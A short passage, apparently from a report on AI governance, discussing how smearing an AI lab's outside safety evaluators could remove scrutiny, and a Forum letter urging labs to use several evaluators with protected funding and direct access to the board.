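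An evaluator's reputation is another target. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Questions about donors and friendships are legitimate, but a hostile lab or state could also use them to get rid of an evaluator whose findings it disliked. If a lab depends on a single evaluator, a successful smear would remove most of its outside scrutiny. In its letter, the Forum asks labs to embed several organisations, let them publish their disagreements, and protect their funding when the findings are unflattering. It also asks labs to let these organisations speak to the board without going through management, which would give the five directors a second source before they vote.
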